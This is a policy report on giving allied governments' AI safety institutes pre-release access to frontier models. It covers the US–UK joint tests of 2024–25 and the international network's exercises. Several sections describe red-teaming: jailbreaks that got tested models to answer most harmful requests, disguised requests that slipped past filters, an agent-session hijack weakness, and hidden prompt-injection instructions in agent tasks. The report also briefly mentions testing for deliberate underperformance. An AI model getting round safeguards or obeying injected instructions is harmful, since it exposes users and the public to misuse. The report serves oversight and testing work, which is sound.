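# Giving allied governments' AI safety institutes access to unreleased frontier models

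## What is shared, with whom, and who decides

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outsiders, including some who work for governments, test new models before release. Britain founded the first state body for this work, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). But nearly all the companies whose models these bodies most want to see are American. A British or Japanese official who wants to examine a new model before release needs a foreign company's consent and, since 2026, may also need the US government's.

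Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Such a model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's involvement or filters, and nobody can recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights, but the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private and let people use the models only through a website or programming interface that the company controls.

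### Models that the public cannot use

A withheld model is one that is not generally available, often because the developer has not finished testing it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they run such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it.

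Other models go only to approved users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, followed in June, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

AI companies use some models only internally. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) told the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. Burnham read the passage aloud to MPs, and Byrne (2026) printed it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A model used this way can matter a great deal even if it is never released to customers, and testers who see models only just before release will see it late or never. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation,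 Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, lists weak controls on this internal use among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

The same model can pass through all three conditions in a few months. Most of the testing agreements concern the period just before release.

### What a government institute does

An institute here means any government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. Britain's AISI is part of the science and technology department and had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the responsible minister (Narayan, 2026). Its American counterpart is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* at NIST, the US standards agency. CAISSI was previously called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation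 (CAISI), and its mandate has changed. It had completed over 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

Private organisations test models too. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks by itself, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how such organisations check developers' own tests, add testing staff, contribute new methods for finding risks, and give outsiders some confidence that the model is safe. An institute provides much of this as well, which raises the question of why a government should do the testing itself.

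One reason to give government institutes access is that some tests require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would really help someone, a tester has to know which steps defeat most attempts, and governments classify much of what they know about that. Private evaluators already test models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but they lack the classified record of what real attackers have tried and where they failed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) therefore overstates the point when it says that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. Not every institute does its classified work in-house. NIST gives CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations and has it coordinate with the defence department and the intelligence agencies.

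The other reason is the duty to warn. A private evaluator reports to the developer and sometimes to the public, while an institute answers to ministers, who are responsible for hospitals, tax systems and power grids that a new model might help someone attack. The UK government wanted its institute to act as an early warning system and share what it learned with other departments. The cryptography findings show why timing matters. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. An allied government whose own testers have not seen the models learns of such weaknesses when Washington or the companies choose to tell it. No public evidence establishes whether a foreign institute would have found the same weaknesses in a few weeks of testing.

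AISI does not license models. The British government said from the start that the institute would have no role in release decisions and was not intended to certify any model as safe.

### Access: how deep, how much information, how long

Developers usually share a model with an institute through hosted access. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester sends requests and receives outputs but never holds the weights. The developer can record every request and end the access at any time.

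Testers often ask for a version of the model without safeguards. A publicly sold model refuses many dangerous requests, partly because its developer trained it to and partly because separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. If the model refuses to write an attack program, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or was stopped by its safeguards, and a user who later gets around them will find out first. The developer therefore supplies a version without the refusal training, turns the filters off, or does both. Testers may also want the ordinary version, to see whether its safeguards hold.

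"Access" covers much more than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful breakdown. It separates how deeply testers can access the model, what information they get about it, and how much time they have. Information means non-public facts about the training data, the settings and tools around the model, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. The paper uses these dimensions to define three access levels.

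| | AL1 ("black-box") | AL2 ("grey-box") | AL3 ("white-box") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; try safeguards-off versions and versions from earlier in training | AL1, plus further training on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, and the filters' responses | AL2, plus a full view of the model's internal states, the ability to change them, and direct inspection of the filters |
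| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards and their measured performance, brief assurances about the developer's own tests | AL1, plus tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
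| What a tester can establish | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak points | A better estimate of the most the model can do; harder tests of the safeguards | Hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance; whether the developer's reported results hold up |

Moving from AL1 to AL2 lets a tester measure how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester with black-box access (AL1) who collects 1,000 answers still has a chance of (1 − 0.001)^1000, about 37 per cent, of never seeing it. A model produces text piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A tester who can see those probabilities (AL2) can calculate the answer's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. The gain is greatest for rare behaviour, which is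 often what a government worries about, but the tester must already have a particular answer in mind.

Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks and reverse engineering. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer even some white-box tools through an interface, so the weights never leave its servers. An ally could in principle study much of a model's inner workings without having a copy it could run itself.

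Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues, but they put the model's raw reasoning and its standing instructions at AL2 instead of AL1. A promise of "AL1 access" could therefore mean different things to the parties who sign it.

The access companies give in practice does not fit any one level either. The 20-day minimum comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out what companies should give external evaluators. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, well short of the time set for AL1. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses, which counts as AL2 access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had tried white-box methods, which fall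 under AL3, on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so institutes may have had more access than they found.

One dimension also cannot fully make up for another. Word probabilities let a tester reach a firm result from fewer samples, which saves some days. But a flaw planted in training may stay invisible from outside, however much documentation the developer provides. A tester with only a week can do little beyond running existing tests, because designing a new one for an unfamiliar ability, or repeating one that failed for a technical reason, takes longer.

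### Three decisions, three deciders

Three parties must each make a decision before an allied institute can test a withheld model and use the results. Journalists often treat the three decisions as one.

The developer decides whether to offer a model, even to its own country's institute. No US statute requires testing before release. By May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give the US institute access to unreleased models, but The Next Web reported that the agreements are not contracts and that a company can withdraw at any time.

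The home government, in practice Washington, decides whether to let a foreign institute in, though its legal position is unusual. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make the vetting of frontier models compulsory. Soon afterwards, according to RUSI, an executive order provided for a voluntary preview by the US government, ahead of any other trusted partner. Then in June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank generally critical of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Whether or not that description is accurate, a company that has watched this happen will take a nominally voluntary request seriously.

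The receiving government decides which departments see the results, how it protects them, what it publishes and what it tells other countries. In 2023 the UK government said it would share its institute's results with other countries where the models would be used, if it could do so safely. An American official weighing British access therefore has to consider who else might receive the results from the British.

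The events of September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a company or a government decided to withhold a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews; access returned after 17 days. Both accounts can be true, because a company that complies with a request has also made a choice. Britain can offer a reluctant company better terms or pass a law, but if the White House is the obstacle, Britain has to negotiate with it.

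AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and only legislation could grant that power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists this among its ten gaps and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ministers have moved more slowly. An earlier promise to put AISI on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, not replace it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually come, but that AISI already received recent models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs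 Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

A law would be of limited help because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less power over a model that a company keeps for its own staff in California, and it could not lift an American export control.

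For now, allied governments have to negotiate access with the developer and its home government. The ally wants to test the model itself, using its own secret information, early enough to protect its own services. The developer risks exposing trade secrets and the weak points of its safeguards, and it gives up staff time shortly before a launch. The home government also risks a leak, and it gives up the advantage of knowing first what the model can do. They can negotiate the depth of access, the information that goes with it, the number of days, the order in which governments see the model, and what the ally may do with the results. These terms conflict with one another. For example, under a US-first review, in which American agencies test a new model before any foreign institute does, each day of American testing leaves the ally one day less before release, unless the developer agrees to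 delay the launch.

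## The US–UK testing partnership, 2023 to 2025

The British government sought early access to American models before it had an institute to test them. In June 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, and tried to broaden the promise.

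### The Bletchley promises

On the summit's second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, France, Germany, Japan and Singapore among the countries, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies. The UK government announced that day that both groups had accepted a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for dangers including threats to national security. It said governments would make sure that outsiders tested frontier models, and that they hoped to share results with other countries "where relevant".

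As the government described them, these promises left open which institute would test which model, how long before release, and with what kind of access. An American company could support government testing in general and still prefer to deal only with the US government.

In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give AISI access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so, according to the summary in the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on public sale, without first giving AISI access. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

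Google DeepMind, the only company that had kept the promise, has its headquarters in London and was therefore the closest to the government making the request. Meta's Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute. His complaint has some merit, because if ten governments each want three weeks with a model, somebody has to pay for the delay or for the staff to handle ten sets of testers at once.

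Anthropic soon changed its practice. The UK's AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and shared its results with the US institute. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's documentation on both points. It notes that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. It also suggests that AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic would surely have mentioned anything deeper, but this inference may be wrong.

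### What the governments and the companies signed

By then the two governments had a framework for passing on such results. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists the same commitments for both sides, but only as things the institutes "intend" to do. These were to develop a shared approach to testing, including methods and technical infrastructure, do research together, explore staff exchanges, carry out at least one joint test, and share information across all their activities. Donelan's statement to MPs, published as UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), said the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods. Both governments said they would seek similar partnerships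 with other countries, and the international network of institutes followed in November 2024.

The memorandum promised less about unreleased models than its reputation suggests. The institutes were to run their joint test on a publicly accessible model, which either could have tested alone. They could share information only as national laws and contracts allowed, so an institute whose contract with a company required confidentiality might be unable to tell the other what it had found.

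The US institute reached its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The only reference to Britain in NIST's announcement is the US institute's plan to give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with AISI.

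NIST plainly expected the two institutes to share some results, because joint feedback would be hard to write without discussing them. But it did not announce that the Americans could pass a model to the British, or that they had to pass on their findings. The UK's AISI needed its own arrangement with each company. It evidently had something of the kind by the autumn, because the institutes' first joint report refers to "their agreements with leading AI companies".

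### Two joint tests in late 2024

The first joint test went further than the memorandum had promised, because the model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was not yet public. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. The second test was of OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December, and the institutes published those findings on 18 December. Both developers saw initial results before releasing their models.

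The two institutes, which signed the Sonnet report as US AISI and UK AISI (2024), ran separate tests and helped each other with methods and interpretation. They worked the same way on o1, according to their second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both reports mention "a limited period of access" without giving the number of days.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning it could use software tools to work through a task in steps. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything done so far. The model proposed a command, which the program ran on an isolated computer. The program then included the result in its next message, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

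Most of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a competitor breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A computer can mark these by checking whether the model found the string. The institutes generally gave a model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A real attacker could also try again. Under this rule the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of the American tasks, while its average success rate per attempt was 26.5 per cent.

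The models are long out of date, so the scores matter now only for what they reveal about the testing.

| Test and institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking tasks (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice in cybersecurity (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
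| Improving machine-learning programs; 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

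#### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records this joint test and a separate assessment by METR, another outside group.

In the hacking tests, each institute's headline comparison between Sonnet and the best comparison model differed by a single task. The US institute found Sonnet slightly behind, with 13 of 40 tasks solved against 14. The UK institute found it slightly ahead at apprentice level, with five of 14 tasks solved (36 per cent) against four (29 per cent). Neither result is strong evidence of a difference in ability. AISI learned more from working by hand through tasks that Sonnet had failed, giving it hints or correcting its steps to see how much human help it needed. In a task with three flaws to exploit, Sonnet consistently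 found two but could not exploit the central one even with hints.

Only the Americans published their biology findings, as AISI chose not to publish its own. The Americans tested the model on a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and gave it software for analysing genetic sequences. With that software, it scored slightly above human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but it did much worse than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures.

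Both institutes broke through the model's safeguards. AISI took its harmful requests from public collections and from a private one it had written with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. It reused, unchanged, an attack it had developed against the older Sonnet. The new model answered 78 per cent of the harmful requests in one public set at the first attempt, and 98 per cent within five. The US institute used the same attack, along with others from public sources and its own staff, and also found that the model answered most of the harmful requests. AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

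The US institute had access at some point to a version of Sonnet without safeguards, which was not publicly available. According to an appendix to the report, the institute used it to grade the answers because an ordinary model might have refused to grade harmful text. The report identifies the tested model as the one Anthropic released, which suggests that the capability scores came from the ordinary version.

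US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether Sonnet was safe to release. They had tuned their agent software to Claude models, so rival models may look weaker than they were. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, and they expected ordinary users to find better techniques than the institutes had time to try.

#### OpenAI's o1

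The o1 test covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but included no separate test of safeguards. OpenAI supplied an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for release and often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but problems remained after a full run, so they ran the whole set again. The faults probably still affected some scores. In one British exercise, where the model had to cope with tools that might not work, o1 succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for its predecessor, o1-preview.

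NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes o1 as largely on par with the comparison models, apart from some new ability in cryptography. In the American tests, which produced that exception, o1 solved every task that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them had. It solved one of these puzzles in all ten attempts, another in three of ten and the last in one of ten. The puzzles came from competitions, and the fastest human teams had solved them in 36, 42 and 65 minutes.

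The overall scores of 45 and 35 per cent each have a standard error of about eight points, so the gap between them is weak evidence that o1 is more capable. The task-by-task comparison is stronger evidence, because o1 solved every task that the other models solved.

In the British hacking tests, by contrast, o1 scored level with or below the upgraded Sonnet, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. The report's summary gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46 per cent, but its results section and NIST both give 36 per cent.

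Both reports include results for the upgraded Sonnet. On the apprentice tasks it scored 36 per cent in November and 46 per cent in December, when AISI counted 13 tasks at that level instead of 14. On the American machine-learning tasks its score fell from 57 per cent to 49 after the institute changed the limits on each attempt. Since the same model's score moved by eight or ten points between tests, a gap of that size between two different models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

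The UK institute again withheld its biology findings. The US institute found that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models. It also turned some multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and the models generally did worse on these, which suggests that they had been using the answer options to guess.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the release, records that the two institutes had tested a version of the model. AISI wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities, which is what a government that wants early warning most needs to know.

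### Months of work on safeguards in 2025

The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names in 2025, and its work with the companies deepened. According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI plan assigned the American institute, by then called CAISI, to work with leading American developers.

In the 2024 joint tests, the institutes mostly measured each model once, shortly before release. In 2025 they worked with Anthropic and OpenAI over months, attacking successive versions of the safeguards while the companies repaired them. Whittaker, a lawyer at the British firm Burges Salmon, summarises the main points in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The companies' contributions included unreleased models, documentation, internal tools and details of the safeguards. AISI had versions of OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, and could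 read the written reasoning of the system that monitored OpenAI's models for dangerous requests. Testers could also see at once how the filters had classified a request, so they did not have to guess why an attack had failed.

Both institutes attacked the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. They found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them, and general methods that worked across many kinds of request. Anthropic repaired some filters individually and changed the system's design in response to other findings. It also used the results in its monitoring and plans for handling incidents.

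The institutes worked on different problems at OpenAI. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and found two previously unknown weaknesses that could have let an attacker, in certain conditions, take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. AISI focused on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, retraining filters and enforcing its rules more strictly.

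The companies credited the arrangement itself as well as the individual findings. According to Whittaker's summary, they reported that early access, immediate information from the filters and prolonged contact with the testers led to more sophisticated discoveries and quicker repairs. At least some of this is probably true, because a tester who can see how a filter works will find its gaps sooner than one who cannot, and companies do not spend money on repairs of that scale to fix trivial problems. But the companies and the institutes were describing their own success, and they did not publish how serious each weakness was or how many the companies' own staff had already found, which readers would need to check the claims.

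### How long the institutes had

UK AISI set out the time and access it wanted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing. It asked for the public version of a model, a version with safeguards off, the ability to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. It also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its requests, because a company that can read the test questions could train a later model to pass the tests.

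It divided its testing into tiers. The lightest tests are automated and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. Standard tests include some manual work and new kinds of attack, and also take one to two weeks. The deepest tests take several weeks and can involve experts attacking the model at length, or experiments on whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help.

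By that measure, AISI had enough time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run its lightest tests but not to check and report the results properly. Charnock and colleagues put the access window at less than a week. The long collaboration on safeguards took place in the same year, so a company's willingness to share a great deal with an institute did not guarantee the institute much time with any particular model.

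It is harder to say how unusual the window was, because the joint reports of 2024 do not state how long access lasted, and Charnock and colleagues found that access periods before release ranged from nothing to more than 20 business days across the industry. A short period can lead testers to miss or overstate a danger because they have no time to recheck a doubtful result. Longer periods can interfere with the release schedule, which is presumably why companies resist them.

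To save time, UK AISI designed its tests and drafted its reports before receiving a model, so that it could spend the access period running tests instead of planning them. It also considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, but admitted that nobody yet knew how similar the two models would have to be.

In 2024 the two institutes appear to have tested at the same time, so the British institute did not have to wait for American results before getting access. This took more of the developer's staff time but added no days to the schedule.

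### What the second government added

Both institutes tested o1 for hacking ability over roughly the same period, but only the American tests showed something new, in the model's cryptography. This is the clearest case of one institute noticing something the other did not.

This supports using two different sets of tests, but it doesn't show that two governments are needed. The American tasks were public, and AISI or a private evaluator could have run them. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also reviewed records of the model's work and judged how realistic the tasks were, a contribution that outsiders would find hard to match. But that expertise came from the home government, and the foreign institute would have benefited from it.

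According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the British and American tests were not standardised. The magazine confuses some of the o1 results, so its report is weak evidence, though the complaint is plausible because the companies have to prepare for both sets of tests. But full standardisation would have had a drawback. If both institutes had used only AISI's hacking tasks, neither would have seen what was new in o1. Common rules for reporting scores would have cleared up much of the confusion without requiring both institutes to run the same tests.

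Britain's contributions are easier to see in the testing tools than in the scores. The US institute ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on Inspect, AISI's testing software, and used AISI's attack on Sonnet's safeguards. These tools saved the Americans work, but an ally could provide both without seeing an unreleased model, since anyone can download Inspect and AISI had developed the attack against a model already on sale. Early access added the chance to try such tools on the new model while the developer could still act on the result.

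The two institutes largely duplicated each other's work on Sonnet's safeguards. They used overlapping sets of harmful requests and one identical attack, and they reached the same conclusion. Repetition has some value in a field where scores move by ten points between tests, and the institutes did grade the answers differently, with AISI recording whether the model had complied and the US institute grading how helpful its answer was. But previous research had already led everyone to expect the safeguards to fail, so showing it a second time added little information.

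The 2025 findings are better evidence for involving a second government. OpenAI credited CAISI with finding the weaknesses in its agent and AISI with finding a dozen or more in its biological safeguards. Without AISI, OpenAI would have had to find the biological weaknesses some other way, and it may well have found some of them. The two institutes were also looking in different places, so a flaw found by only one is not necessarily one the other would have missed. CAISI might have done the biological work given the time and staff. Still, by dividing the work, two capable government testers examined more of OpenAI's product than either would have alone.

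For Anthropic's filters even that much is uncertain. Whittaker reports the findings of AISI and CAISI together, without attributing each weakness to one institute.

AISI withheld its biology findings in both joint tests, although biology may be the area where a second government's testing matters most. Governments have good reasons not to publish the information a model can give about pathogens. AISI may have used secret British knowledge to find something that the Americans missed, or it may have found nothing new. Only officials in London and Washington can compare the two sets of results, and only if their contracts with the companies allow it. The public therefore has to take the two governments' word on whether allied testing helps to identify biological weapons risks.

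## The international network of institutes, 2024 to early 2026

The US–UK partnership covered a single ally. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November.

### Members and promises

The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Germany and Italy had also signed the Seoul statement of intent. But in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the last member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

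The members' mission statement described the network as a forum. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch says the network would align members' approaches and build a scientific basis for safe AI. Members also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, a joint statement on assessing risks, and the results of their first joint test.

The network was not based on a treaty, and its members took on no duty to share unreleased models or their findings from testing them. Most could not have shared a model anyway, because under hosted access only the developer can give another tester access.

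### Three joint tests

The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| | Llama exercise | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results presented | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
| Members taking part | Singapore, UK, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK | The same nine |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models, one of them closed |
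| Subject | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages | Data leaks, fraud and hacking by AI agents |

In the Llama exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the same public question sets on the same model, whose weights Meta had published. Their experts met weekly and recorded each choice, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers. They knew that two of the question sets were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. According to NIST, they wanted to learn how to run a test jointly and were not looking for new results. Singapore's institute had no part in the British and American test of the unreleased Claude 3.5 Sonnet that same autumn.

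The language exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), was much larger. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the prompts and sent the answers to the other institutes, whose native speakers marked each one as acceptable or not. A separate AI model also marked the answers so that the institutes could see how far to trust automatic marking.

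The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic judge can miss such answers, and the institutes concluded that people still had to check its ratings. The numbers are only indicative because each language was tested in a single run and most had few human graders.

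In the half of the agent exercise that Singapore led, two models had to carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as a mailbox or a bank account. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. France contributed tasks and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that, on average, the better model behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks and the other in 23 per cent.

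Those figures make the models look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task and, in some cases, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The automatic judges disagreed with the human markers in roughly a quarter of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

The UK led the hacking half of the joint testing exercise. The UK's institute, Australia's team and the EU's AI Office ran two open models through 119 public "capture the flag" tasks, then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes, and after five attempts at a task, further attempts did little to make the scores more certain. An institute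 with only a few days to test a model before release could use findings like these to decide what to leave out. However, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that more capable models might make better use of a larger text allowance.

The results were also hard to report consistently. The full report says that more randomness hurt the model it calls E and left F largely unaffected, while the British summary swaps the two models.

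The network has pooled methods but not access, and no unreleased model appears in any of this work. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all had public weights. The institutes withheld the names of the models in the agent exercise, and at least one was closed, but neither the report nor the British summary mentions early access to any of them.

Institutes can also use a country's methods without that country's involvement. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, but the testers ran 40 of the hacking tasks on software that the American institute had published.

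### The American institute's new names and mandate

The US had chaired the network and helped run the Llama exercise, but it was not among the participants in the next two exercises. The US institute was also left out of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI, complaining that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute would keep testing models for weaknesses but pay more attention to their commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Axios reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's duties largely unchanged, including its work with other countries. The United States was still taking part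 in the network that July, when it sent representatives to the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The second renaming probably had little to do with testing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the new term as the government's preferred wording for official documents. By late October the institute was using its present name, CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence".

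CAISI's mandate matters more to allies than its name. According to NIST, one of its tasks is to represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is also supposed to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

That clause does not forbid the institute to work with foreign testers. CAISI could even welcome a body like Britain's AISI, which cannot block a release, as proof that voluntary testing makes regulation unnecessary. The EU's AI Office is a harder case because it belongs to the network and also enforces the EU's AI Act, so a finding that an American model was dangerous could become grounds for action against the company that made it. An American official who took the mandate literally would therefore have a reason to keep unreleased models away from the whole network, even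 if the official trusted the British.

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The White House had also recently become more involved. Officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If this continues, allies will lose access to research that was once public, and when they talk to CAISSI they may in practice be dealing with the White House.

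### A new name and a British coordinator

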